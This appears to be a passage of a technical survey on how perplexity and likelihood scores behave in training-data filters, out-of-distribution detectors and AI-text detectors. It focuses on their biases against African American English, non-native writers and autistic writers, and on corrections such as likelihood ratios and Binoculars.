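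The researchers also ran the filters on text with a more certain origin: interviews with AAE speakers, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters ranked the interviews above both other sources, and 12 ranked tweets above lyrics. This is better evidence that filters distinguish between kinds of AAE text, but without matched SAE texts, it cannot measure a penalty for dialect.

The argument that perplexity filters penalise AAE therefore relies mostly on the loss gap that Yang found between texts with the same meaning. No one has measured how many real AAE documents a working filter removes, and the number would depend on the band, the cut-off and the scoring model.

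### Cut-offs for separate groups

One correction is to compare documents only with others in the same group, such as a domain or language. The bilingual dataset CCI4.0 (2025) sets perplexity cut-offs within each domain. BhashaKritika (2025), a dataset for Indian languages, uses a separate threshold for each language. Beam (November 2026) goes further, with a separate processing pipeline for each domain.

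If a developer keeps the best-scoring half of each domain, each legal contract is compared only with other contracts, and each forum post only with other forum posts. A difference in average perplexity between the two domains then no longer affects how much of each is kept, whether the difference comes from source entropy, tokenization or training share. Separate thresholds for each language also prevent the result in Seo and colleagues' experiment, where Chinese articles counted as outliers only because there were few of them.

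The correction has a drawback when domains differ in quality. If one domain is 80% spam and another is 10% spam, keeping half of each retains a lot of spam from the first and discards good text from the second. Developers can set a different cut-off for each domain, but they then need evidence of quality other than perplexity.

Group cut-offs also protect only the groups that a developer has defined. An AAE post on a forum is still ranked against SAE posts from the same forum. A separate cut-off for AAE would require a way to find AAE documents, and a dialect is much harder to identify than many websites and languages. The classifier that Deas and colleagues used was wrong about most of the documents it selected from C4.

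In the closest available test, Seo and colleagues repeated their experiment on a pool of mostly GitHub code. Perplexity filtering raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's symbolic score from 9.51 to 11.21, whereas on Dolma it had lowered that score. This suggests that perplexity can distinguish better code from worse code even if it is a poor way to choose between code and prose. The evidence is limited, because the smaller model's score fell slightly, from 10.15 to 9.82, and scores on mathematical tasks were close to chance in every condition. The researchers also did not combine separately filtered domains into one training set.

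Lucy et al. and Deas et al. audited only filters that apply one scale to all documents, so their results provide no evidence about what the group cut-offs in CCI4.0, BhashaKritika or Beam preserve.

A simpler safeguard is to set the proportions of the training mixture after filtering. *LegalOne*, for instance, filters first and then trains on general and legal text in a ratio of 4 to 6. The filter cannot change the balance between these two categories, although it can still change the balance within each. Seo and colleagues similarly suggest adding code or mathematical data back after filtering if the model needs those skills. This works for sources available in bulk, but everyday AAE is not one of them.

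### Subtracting a second model's loss

Another correction is older. Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, proposed scoring each text with two models. One learns from a target corpus, such as Wikipedia, and the other from a general sample of the pool. The score is the difference between their losses:

score(x) = loss under the target model − loss under the general model

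Developers keep the texts with the lowest scores, a method known as **cross-entropy difference** selection. The score is a log-likelihood ratio per token with its sign reversed. The Wikipedia classifier in *AboutMe* also compares Wikipedia with the web and learns something similar.

Here is an example with invented losses, in nats per token:

| Document | Target model (Wikipedia) | General model (pool) | Difference |
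|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entry | 3.0 | 3.3 | −0.3 |
| Chemistry article with many rare terms | 4.4 | 4.9 | −0.5 |
| Forum thread in AAE | 4.8 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Shop page listing products | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

A filter with a cut-off of 4.0 on the target model's loss would reject the chemistry article because of its rare terms. Those terms also raise the general model's loss, so subtracting that loss moves the article to first place. It also moves the forum thread to last place, behind the list of products. The general model was trained on some forum posts and the target model on almost none, so the thread looks especially unlike Wikipedia.

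Cross-entropy difference thus removes the unpredictability that both models share, including much of the effect of word frequency and source entropy, and leaves the difference in what the models have learned, which it is meant to measure. The score works well for a developer who wants text like Wikipedia, but for one who wants good writing from any source, it replaces a preference for predictable text with a preference for text like the target corpus. A target corpus that included good writing in African American English (AAE) would change that preference, but someone would have to collect it.

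Moore and Lewis evaluated their selections by how well the resulting model predicted text from the target domain. Their test included no text from other domains, so it could not reveal the loss of those domains. Seo and colleagues tested a related method, DSIR, more broadly. DSIR weights texts by comparing n-gram frequencies instead of the losses of two models. With books and Wikipedia as the target, DSIR lowered the symbolic score from 13.22 to 12.67, while perplexity filtering lowered it to 7.91. However, DSIR had a lower average score than perplexity filtering, and the experiment did not measure DSIR's effect on dialects.

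### Filtering less

Developers can also reduce the harm from any filter by removing less text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) examined the steps that produced DCLM-Baseline, one of the corpora with very little AAE. Three cleaning filters, each applied alone, left between 28.2% and 50.4% of the original pool. The full set of cleaning rules left 13%, and removing duplicates and applying a quality classifier reduced this to 2.1%. In the paper's experiments, training was "surprisingly resilient" to more loosely filtered data.

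Those experiments weaken the case for strict filtering in general, although they did not involve perplexity filters. A stricter filter may largely just make training more efficient. Ankner and colleagues' unpruned models needed up to 45% more training steps to reach the same averages as the pruned models. A developer with enough computing power could train for longer and keep more code, papers and dialect writing in the training data.

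## Detecting unfamiliar inputs by likelihood

A detector of unfamiliar inputs, unlike a quality filter, should respond to training share, because models are often confidently wrong on inputs unlike their training data. The simplest method of **out-of-distribution detection**, which dates to a 1994 proposal by Christopher Bishop, is to fit a model to the training data and flag any input whose likelihood is below a threshold. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of held-out familiar inputs pass.

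Researchers use the **AUROC**, as *AP-OOD* does, to compare scores without choosing a threshold. The AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar input looks more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and a result far below that means the score ranks the two groups in the wrong order.

### Unseen images with high likelihoods

Bishop's method failed badly on images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, an image model, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of objects such as dogs, horses and trucks. The model gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN, than to the CIFAR-10 photographs, even though its training data contained no photographs of house numbers. The same happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten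 digits.

The table gives average losses in bits per dimension, which is the base-2 log loss divided by the number of values in the image. Each colour image here has 3,072 values.

| Training images | Unseen images | Loss on new images of the training kind | Loss on unseen images | Loss on unseen images for a model trained on that kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 3.464 | 2.389 | 2.057 |
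| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 2.958 | 1.833 | 1.262 |

The last column gives an estimate of the effect of unfamiliarity. A model trained on house numbers has a loss of 2.057 on them, which can stand in for their source entropy. The CIFAR-10 model's loss on house numbers is 0.33 bits higher because it wasn't trained on them. But when each collection has its own model, house numbers are about 1.41 bits easier to predict than CIFAR-10 photographs. This difference in source entropy is about four times as large as the effect of unfamiliarity and works in the opposite direction.

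Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with two other types of image model, and averaging five Glow models did not remove it. Images of a single colour had an even lower loss, 0.589 bits. The researchers attribute the result to the spread of the pixel values. House numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them, so they fall in the middle of the range that the model learned. Lowering the contrast of images raised their likelihood, as this explanation predicts. The explanation also fits the finding that a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood.

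Diffusion models, a newer kind of model that generates images by gradually removing noise, have the same problem. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024), Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues trained diffusion models on four image collections and found that the choice of training collection had surprisingly little effect on how the four collections ranked by likelihood.

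Training frequency only partly explains a likelihood score. A source absent from the training data can score better than the training data itself, so an auditor cannot infer from a source's loss whether it was common or rare in training.

### Subtracting an estimate of complexity

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, argued that likelihood mostly reflects how simple an image is. When they simplified images of random noise by averaging larger and larger blocks of pixels, the likelihood under a model trained on CIFAR-10 rose. They also measured an image's complexity by its size after lossless compression. Across 12 image collections, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10.

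Their correction subtracts the compressed size L(x), also in bits per dimension, from the loss:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A higher S indicates a less familiar input. The formula is equivalent to a likelihood ratio, because a compressor that needs L bits for a file implicitly assigns it a probability of 2^(−L). The compressor is the reference model, and it has not been fitted to any particular dataset.

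The following AUROC values are for two types of model trained on CIFAR-10:

| Images compared with the training images | Glow, loss alone | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, loss alone | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 8.3% | 95.0% | 8.3% | 92.9% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 93.1% | 59.9% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (similar photographs, other objects) | 58.2% | 73.6% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
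| TinyImageNet (varied photographs) | 66.3% | 71.6% | 64.2% | 58.9% |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 56.4% | 61.8% | 50.6% | 51.4% |

The correction works best for collections that differ greatly in complexity from the training data. It helped much less on CIFAR-100, whose images are about as complex as those in CIFAR-10, and with PixelCNN++ it hardly helped.

The last row compares the training images with new images from the same collection, so a detector should ideally score 50%. With Glow, the correction moved the score further from 50%. Removing differences in complexity seems to have made it easier to detect whether an image had been in the training data.

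For the same reason, subtracting complexity would not remove an effect of training share. Source entropy cancels, as it does in cross-entropy difference, but a compressor's excess loss does not depend on the language model's training data, so the whole effect of training share remains. Here is an invented example in nats per token, with a compressor that always needs 1.5 nats more than the source entropy:

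| Source | Source entropy | Excess loss | Model's loss | Compressor's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, common in training | 3.0 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 4.5 | −1.4 |
| Dialect posts, rare in training | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | −1.0 |
| Form letters, absent from training | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.7 | −0.7 |

The form letters look the most familiar by loss alone, although the training data contained none. The corrected score ranks the three sources correctly for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but the dialect posts still score 0.4 nats worse than the news. A developer who wanted to flag harmful prompts or low-quality text would therefore have removed a nuisance factor but kept the frequency confound.

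Real compressors also treat inputs less evenly than the invented one does. A general-purpose text compressor starts with no built-in information about any language and relies mostly on repetition, so it would estimate the complexity of a short prompt poorly.

### Subtracting a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a similar failure in genetics. A program that identifies bacteria from DNA will often encounter species that nobody has catalogued. To imitate this, they trained a model on ten classes of bacteria known before 2011 and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. Each DNA sequence was 250 letters long.

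Likelihood alone gave an AUROC of only 62.6%. The researchers found that the likelihood depended heavily on **GC-content**, the percentage of a sequence's letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. A sequence from an unknown class could get a high likelihood just because it had a common mix of letters.

Their diagnosis divides an input into background, such as the overall mix of letters, and patterns specific to the familiar classes. To measure the background, they trained a second model with the same architecture on corrupted copies of the same data. For most of their experiments, replacing 10% to 20% of the letters at random worked well. This corruption damages longer patterns while leaving much of the overall composition intact. With p₀ for the background model, the score is

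LLR(x) = ln p(x) − ln p₀(x)

and a low value indicates an unfamiliar input. If both models predict the background equally well, it cancels.

The ratio raised the AUROC to 75.5%, higher than any alternative in the experiment, including a group of 20 classifiers (69.5%). It was also much less sensitive to GC-content. With the threshold set for a true-positive rate of 80%, the false-positive rate fell from 66.1% to 47.4%, which is still high for medical use. Detection tended to be better for bacteria that were genetically further from the familiar ones.

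The gains on images were larger. For clothing and handwritten digits, the AUROC rose from 8.9% to 99.4%. Most pixels in a picture of a digit are black, and the proportion of black pixels correlated with likelihood at 0.85.

Setting up the background model requires some knowledge of what unfamiliar inputs look like. Ren and colleagues chose the corruption rate using another 60 classes of bacteria, discovered between 2011 and 2016. They report that simulated examples can replace real ones.

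The ratio can remove the effect of letter frequency, because both models learn which letters are common, much as subtracting word frequency can correct a sentence's score. It does not correct for a whole class's share of the training data. If one class made up only a tiny part of that data, the main model would learn few of its distinctive patterns and have little advantage over the background model. The ratio would then be close to zero, as it is for an unknown class, and the detector would flag the rare class too. The experiment could not measure this effect because the researchers sampled the same number of sequences from each class.

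Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, avoid training a second model. A diffusion model learns to remove noise of different strengths, and its loss at low noise levels depends mostly on fine detail, which is similar across many image collections. They use this part of the loss as the background and compare it with the loss over all noise levels. On clothing and digits, the AUROC rose from 78.4% to up to 100%. The method still depends on how well the model learned the larger structures in its training images, so much of the effect of training share would remain.

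### Typicality tests

Another approach treats a very high likelihood as suspicious too. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, with a loss of 105 nats, but almost every real sequence contains about 100 tails and has a loss near 325 nats. A report of 1,000 heads would therefore be suspicious, even though no other sequence is more probable.

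The **typical set** contains the sequences whose loss is close to the average. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed testing whether inputs belong to it. For a single input, the score is

|ln p(x) − average ln p on held-out training data|

and a high value indicates an unfamiliar input. The test caught several of the image collections on which likelihood alone had failed. Serrà and colleagues point out, however, that the original version needs a batch of inputs of the same kind, while a prompt filter usually has to judge one input at a time.

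Typicality tests do not estimate each input's complexity, so the effects of unfamiliarity and simplicity on loss can cancel out. In the invented example above, suppose the average loss is 3.1 nats per token. The test would flag the form letters, whose loss is 1.1 below average, before the dialect posts, whose loss is 0.4 above it. But if the form letters had a source entropy of 2.3 instead of 1.2, their loss would be average and the test would pass them. The test does not remove any of the effect of training share on the dialect posts' loss. It can also flag harmless text that is unusually easy to predict.

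### Dependence on how the data are represented

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object that even a perfect model would not solve the problem. For continuous data, a likelihood is a density, meaning probability per unit of volume, and volumes depend on the choice of coordinates. If z = f(x) is another way of recording the same data, the densities are related by

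p(z) = p(x) / |∂f/∂x|

where the denominator measures how much f stretches the space around x.

Suppose a measurement is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 everywhere, so no value looks less likely than another. If a technician records the square of each measurement instead, 0.1 becomes 0.01, where the density is 5, and 0.9 becomes 0.81, where the density is about 0.56. The larger value now looks nine times less likely, although the records contain the same information.

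Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give the inputs almost any ranking by density, and that it can swap the densities of a normal input and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Typicality tests use the same densities, so they have the same weakness. In one constructed image, a few white pixels stand out against many shades of black. The white pixels are rare but occupy a tiny region of the colour space, so their density equals that of the black ones. Density rankings and typicality tests would both miss the white pixels and flag a particular dark grey.

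Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 photographs from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness, which changed their likelihood scores by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension. That range is wider than the 1.08-bit gap between CIFAR-10 and the house numbers, so changing the colour format could alter which photographs a detector flags.

A likelihood ratio avoids the problem in theory, because the stretching factor is the same for both densities and cancels. But choosing the reference distribution amounts to guessing what anomalies look like. Dauncey and colleagues add that corrupting the training data can bring back the dependence on coordinates, since replacing pixels with uniformly random ones requires choosing a colour scale. Their alternative measures how strongly an input would change each layer of the model if training continued on it. This measure does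 not depend on the coordinates, and it outperformed a typicality test for most combinations of models and image collections. Its premise is that training has already adjusted the model to familiar data, so the measure should also respond to training share.

*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) computes likelihoods on the output of pre-trained image encoders instead of on pixels. It reports results comparable to the best existing methods, but its method worked poorly with one common type of encoder.

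The mathematical objection does not apply directly to text, because a language model assigns probabilities, not densities, to discrete items. Le Lan and Dinh note that a similar choice arises in deciding what counts as an item, for example through tokenization. A rarer dialect spelling gets a lower probability if the system scores each spelling separately, but not if it first converts all spellings of a word to one standard form.

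### Likelihood ratios for text

Text detectors fail in similar ways to image detectors. *AP-OOD* tested a summarising model trained on BBC news by giving it articles from other sources and measuring the perplexity of its summaries. For articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, the AUROC was 41.7%, worse than guessing, possibly because such models sometimes respond to unfamiliar articles with a stock sentence about copyright, which is easy to predict. Across four outside collections, perplexity had an average AUROC of 63.8%. The paper's own method, which examines the model's internal representation of each token, averaged 96.4%.

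With Pythia-160M, the advantage was smaller (86.7% compared with 77.6%). Perplexity did no better than guessing on the companies' annual reports. These contain a lot of standard wording, so low source entropy may have hidden their unfamiliarity, as it did for house numbers.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use a reference model that many developers already have. A company that wants an assistant for legal questions usually takes a general base model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on legal text. The score compares the two:

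S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

Fine-tuning raises the probability of text like the fine-tuning data, so a high ratio indicates that the input comes from elsewhere. These are AUROC values for Llama 2 with seven billion parameters:

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Likelihood alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Short film-review excerpts (SST-2) | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews (IMDB) | 75.5% | 100.0% |
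| Requests to a voice assistant (SNIPS) | Requests of two other kinds | 91.2% | 99.3% |
| Requests in 150 categories (CLINC150) | Requests outside them | 82.1% | 91.7% |
| Ordinary emails (Enron) | Spam | 72.1% | 99.1% |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 96.0% | 86.6% |

The first row exaggerates the benefit because Zhang and colleagues used the likelihood of the whole text, and the newsgroup posts were much longer than the review excerpts. Using loss per token would have removed much of that problem without a second model. Length may also have helped the ratio, because a long familiar text provides more evidence in favour of the fine-tuned model. But length cannot be the main reason the ratio succeeded, since the ratio also did well on the short requests to voice assistants.

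The method performed poorly on short questions. With a model fine-tuned for mathematics, the ratio for the question alone detected general-knowledge questions with an AUROC of 21%. The researchers then had the model answer each question and computed the ratio for the answer given the question, which raised the AUROC to 74%. With a model fine-tuned on law, the ratio for the answer given the question reached 39%, while the ratio for the answer alone reached 91%. A developer would need examples of unfamiliar questions to know which version to use.

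Of all the methods here, this ratio has the best chance of removing an effect of pre-training share. If a dialect was rare in the base model's training data, both models start from the same poor knowledge of it, and much of the resulting excess loss should cancel. Here is an invented example for a banking assistant, in nats per token:

| Message | Base model's loss | Fine-tuned model's loss | Difference |
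|---|---|---|---|
| Banking question in SAE | 3.0 | 2.3 | −0.7 |
| Banking question in AAE | 3.6 | 3.0 | −0.6 |
| Cooking question in SAE | 2.8 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

The fine-tuned model's loss alone makes the AAE banking question look less familiar than the cooking question, but the difference in loss correctly groups the two banking questions together. This grouping depends on the model applying what it learned during fine-tuning to both varieties. If the fine-tuning data contained only SAE and the loss on the AAE question fell only to 3.5, the difference would be −0.1, close to that of the cooking question. The ratio would then be affected by a variety's share of the fine-tuning data instead of its share of the pre-training data. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pre-training corpora, so a developer can at least inspect them and add missing varieties. Zhang and colleagues did not test dialects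 or vary the share of any source.

The same cancellation explains why the ratio did worse than likelihood alone on spam text messages. Spammers often misspell words deliberately to get past filters, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the base model is a poor reference for such text because it represents ordinary language. Both models assign the misspellings low probability, so their effect largely cancels. A correction that protects writers with unfamiliar spellings can therefore also hide attackers who misspell words on purpose. When the researchers fine-tuned the reference model on examples of spam, the AUROC rose from 86.6% to 100%, but this requires knowing in advance what the attack looks like.

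*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) criticises such ratios because they require running two models and assume that the base model covers every kind of anomaly. Its safety filter, T3, judges how typical a prompt is without using a language model's likelihood. Three encoders convert each prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and T3 flags the prompt if it falls too far outside a set of about 40,000 harmless ones. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the offensive posts in one test, T3 wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best alternative.

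This comparison may overstate how well T3 recognises harm. In each test, the harmful examples came from a separate dataset, such as a collection of offensive tweets, while the harmless ones came from held-out parts of the collection T3 used as its reference. A filter could do well just by telling tweets from instructions to a chatbot. Ganguly and colleagues also report consistent results in more than 14 languages with a filter fitted only to English. If the harmless prompts in those tests were all in English, the results do not show how often T3 would reject a harmless prompt in another language. A separate test, in which T3 made 75% fewer excessive refusals than traditional methods, is better evidence that it does not just reject unfamiliar text.

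T3 avoids the effect of word frequency on likelihood, but a harmless prompt can still be too far from the reference collection if the collection contains few prompts like it. The encoders may also represent a rare dialect less accurately. The reference collection is easier to correct than a language model's training data, because a developer could add harmless prompts in AAE and refit the filter without retraining the encoders.

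## Flagging text as machine-written or anomalous

Many detectors of machine-written text use the same likelihood score as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, but they flag the most predictable text instead of the least predictable. A false positive can lead a school to accuse a student of cheating.

### Why low perplexity counts as evidence

A chatbot writes by repeatedly picking a token from among those it gives a high probability. People choose words to express something a model has no access to in advance, so their writing contains more tokens that the model would give a low probability. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) explain the difference roughly this way in *Luminol-AIDetect*. A detector rarely has access to the model that wrote the text, but it can usually use another model instead. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, suspect that this works because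 modern models have nearly identical components and learn largely from Common Crawl data from similar periods.

The difference in loss between human and machine-written text can be large. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) compared Czech news, magazines and books with imitations by GPT-4o. Under Llama 3.2 1B, the average loss (which the paper calls entropy) was 3.30 nats per token for the human texts and 2.14 for the imitations. A cut-off of 2.72, halfway between the two averages, would catch about 98% of the imitations and flag about 2% of the human texts.

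The same cut-off would work badly on other kinds of writing. The last column below estimates how much human text it would flag, using the paper's means and standard deviations and assuming that losses follow a normal distribution within each group:

| Human-written Czech text | Mean loss | Estimated share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Essays by non-native speakers | 3.48 | 9% |
| News, magazines and books | 3.30 | 2% |
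| Essays by native-speaking schoolchildren | 3.19 | 17% |
| Online news | 2.82 | 39% |
| Wikipedia articles | 2.40 | 86% |
| Thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021 | 2.34 | 85% |

Al Ali and colleagues think that Wikipedia and online news have low losses because the model saw such text in training. The real Wikipedia articles had a loss 0.90 nats lower than the real texts of the first corpus. But GPT-4o's imitations of Wikipedia articles, which were new to the scoring model, also had a loss 0.47 nats lower than the imitations of the first corpus. About half of the 0.90-nat difference could therefore come from the encyclopedic style, which leaves at most the other half for familiarity with the articles.

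### Essays by non-native speakers of English

The best-known evidence of bias comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven widely used detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays and 5.19% of the American ones as machine-written. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays.

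Liang and colleagues then had ChatGPT change the vocabulary, making the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's and the American essays more like a non-native speaker's:

| Essays | Change in vocabulary | Flagged before | Flagged after | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL | Richer | 61.22% | 11.77% | Rose |
| American | Simpler | 5.19% | 56.65% | Fell |

The first edit is more informative. ChatGPT had helped to write the revised TOEFL essays, so a detector of machine authorship should have flagged more of them than of the originals, but it flagged far fewer. With the American essays, simpler wording and ChatGPT's involvement would both be expected to raise the flagging rate, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

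Simple wording is a better explanation for these results than learners' essays being common in the training data. Such essays are presumably much rarer online than writing by native speakers, which would raise their loss. When Al Ali and colleagues scored the same two sets of essays, the TOEFL essays had a loss of 2.50 and the American ones 2.99. If context helps prediction equally in both sets, a token that is ten times as common has a surprisal 2.3 nats lower. The gap would then arise if about a fifth of the tokens in the TOEFL essays were ten times as common as their counterparts in the American essays.

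Word frequency is part of the frequency confound, but a small vocabulary also lowers source entropy, because a writer with fewer words to choose from is easier for any model to predict. Adding learners' essays to the scoring model's training data would lower the loss on those essays further, so a detector with a fixed cut-off would flag more of them.

The two groups also differed in age and assigned task, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, already an old model. A comparison within one genre supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Among 1,574 accepted papers from a machine-learning conference, all submitted before ChatGPT's release, abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity (p = 0.035). *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review about medical students, reports similar errors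 across six experiments, with median false-positive rates of 55.7% for non-native speakers of English and 3.2% for native speakers.

### Grammar errors, editing and other groups of writers

In Czech, the difference in loss is reversed. Al Ali and colleagues compared 450 essays by non-native speakers, who had studied Czech for at least two years, with 450 by native-speaking schoolchildren. The non-native essays had the higher loss, 3.48 against 3.19. The researchers' explanation is that a limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, but grammar and spelling errors make it less so, and Czech has many word endings to get wrong. A detector that relied on perplexity would flag the schoolchildren's essays more often.

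None of the three detectors they tested works openly with perplexity. One classifies texts by their word counts, another is a fine-tuned language model, and the third is Plagramme, a commercial product whose method is not public. The researchers found no systematic bias against non-native speakers:

| Detector | Non-native essays flagged | Native essays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 8.7% | 6.2% |
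| Fine-tuned language model | 32.6% | 37.7% |
| Plagramme | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The detectors' scores correlated only weakly with loss, at 0.2 or less on average. They still made large errors on some genres. The word-count detector, for example, flagged 80% of the thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT. Plagramme also flagged 23.1% of Liang and colleagues' TOEFL essays and none of their American ones. Its scores for those essays had almost no correlation with loss, so something other than perplexity probably caused the remaining bias.

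Comparing native and non-native writers always risks comparing different topics too. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this by comparing each text with itself. They obtained 135,389 documents, mostly academic, from an English editing service, each in the author's original version and in a version corrected by a native-speaking editor. They ran 13 detectors on both. These are four of the results for the 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use:

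| Detector | Basis of the score | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Average log-probability | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Log-probability relative to alternative wordings | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 21.9% | 8.9% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 75.8% | 70.1% |

The flagging rates mean little, because Park and colleagues converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. For log-likelihood, this flags any text with a loss below 5 nats, or a perplexity below 148, which includes nearly all ordinary prose. The change in scores between versions of a text is more informative. Editing moved the log-likelihood score slightly towards "machine", and heavier editing tended to move it further. Editing moved the score from MAGE, a trained classifier, towards "human" by a larger amount, which means that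 MAGE penalised unpolished writing. The study had no texts originally written by native speakers, so it could not measure bias between native and non-native writers.

Liang and colleagues' ChatGPT edits brought less common words into learners' essays and made them look more human. The likelihood result goes in the opposite direction, but it involves professional editors, who also remove mistakes and so make text more predictable. *Amplifying, Not Learning* reports the same effect with a trained detector, which gave non-native essays a 0.15 to 0.21 higher estimated probability of being machine-written after minimal grammar corrections.

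In that paper, fluent writers were most at risk of being wrongly flagged. At its default threshold, the detector flagged 33.5% of professional journalism and 70% of formal essays by native-speaking students. The paper argues that the detector responds to predictability rather than familiarity. It flagged 4.9% of human answers held out from its training set and 4.5% of those it had trained on, but 72.3% of scripted dialogue, which it had never seen. These results rule out familiarity with the detector's own labelled training examples as the explanation. However, the underlying language model had already been trained on a much larger corpus, and the test does not measure how common each kind of text was in that corpus.

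Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, examined complaints that detectors often misjudge autistic writers. They ran a classifier that OpenAI had trained to recognise GPT-2's output on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. After adjusting for length, perplexity and other features, the odds of a flag were 25% higher for posts from the autism forums. When they cut all posts to 300 words, the odds were 50% higher.

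Perplexity cannot explain this difference, since it was about equal in the two groups and, if anything, slightly higher in the autism forums. It also did not significantly predict the classifier's output for the 300-word posts. The posts were not matched by topic, and writers were assumed to be autistic or not based on the forum they posted in, so the difference may partly reflect what people were writing about.

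### Correcting the score with a second model

*Amplifying, Not Learning* points out that the ideal test is a likelihood ratio between how probable a text is as machine writing and how probable it is as human writing. Perplexity stands in for only the first probability, so a low score shows that a text is predictable but not that it is more probable as machine writing than as human writing.

Hans and colleagues' detector, Binoculars, supplies a baseline from a second model. It needs two closely related models with the same tokenizer, by default Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, Falcon-7B-Instruct. The score divides the text's loss by a second quantity, the logarithm of the **cross-perplexity**:

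B = loss under the tuned model / log cross-perplexity

log cross-perplexity = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σᵥ p_base(v | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ln p_tuned(v | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The result is the average loss the tuned model would have if the base model had chosen each next token. A low B means that the text is more predictable than expected from its context. Hans and colleagues classify a text as machine-written when B is below 0.901.

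Suppose that only three tokens are possible at some position, with these invented probabilities:

| Token | Base model | Tuned model | Surprisal under the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

Weighting the surprisals by the base model's probabilities gives 1.08 nats, the log cross-perplexity at this position. In a long text where every position is like this one, an author who picks the three tokens 50%, 30% and 20% of the time also has a loss of 1.08 nats, so B is 1. If the author instead picks them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, the loss is 0.83 nats and B is 0.77, so Binoculars flags the text as machine-written.

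The baseline matters most when a prompt asks for something odd. Hans and colleagues had GPT-4 write about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words are surprising without the prompt, so the text's loss was 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine writing. But the odd subject also raised the expected loss to about 3.0, so the ratio of the two, B, was only 0.73, and the text was correctly classified as machine-written.

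In the original tests, Binoculars detected over 90% of machine-written texts at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. It correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a website for learners of English, and correcting the essays' grammar did not change that figure. Binoculars also removes the penalty for formal prose. *Amplifying, Not Learning* measured how often a formal human text looks more machine-like than an informal one, where 50% would mean no preference, and found 67.5% for loss alone and 45.4% for Binoculars. Park and colleagues also report almost no false positives for Binoculars, but they convert higher ratios into higher AI scores, the reverse of the original rule, so their result is hard to interpret.

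Well-known documents remain a problem. Hans and colleagues scored 11 famous or published texts, including these:

| Text | Loss | Log cross-perplexity | B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 | Machine |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.81 | Machine |
| Excerpt from the *Cosmos* series | 2.39 | 2.83 | 0.85 | Machine |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 | Human |
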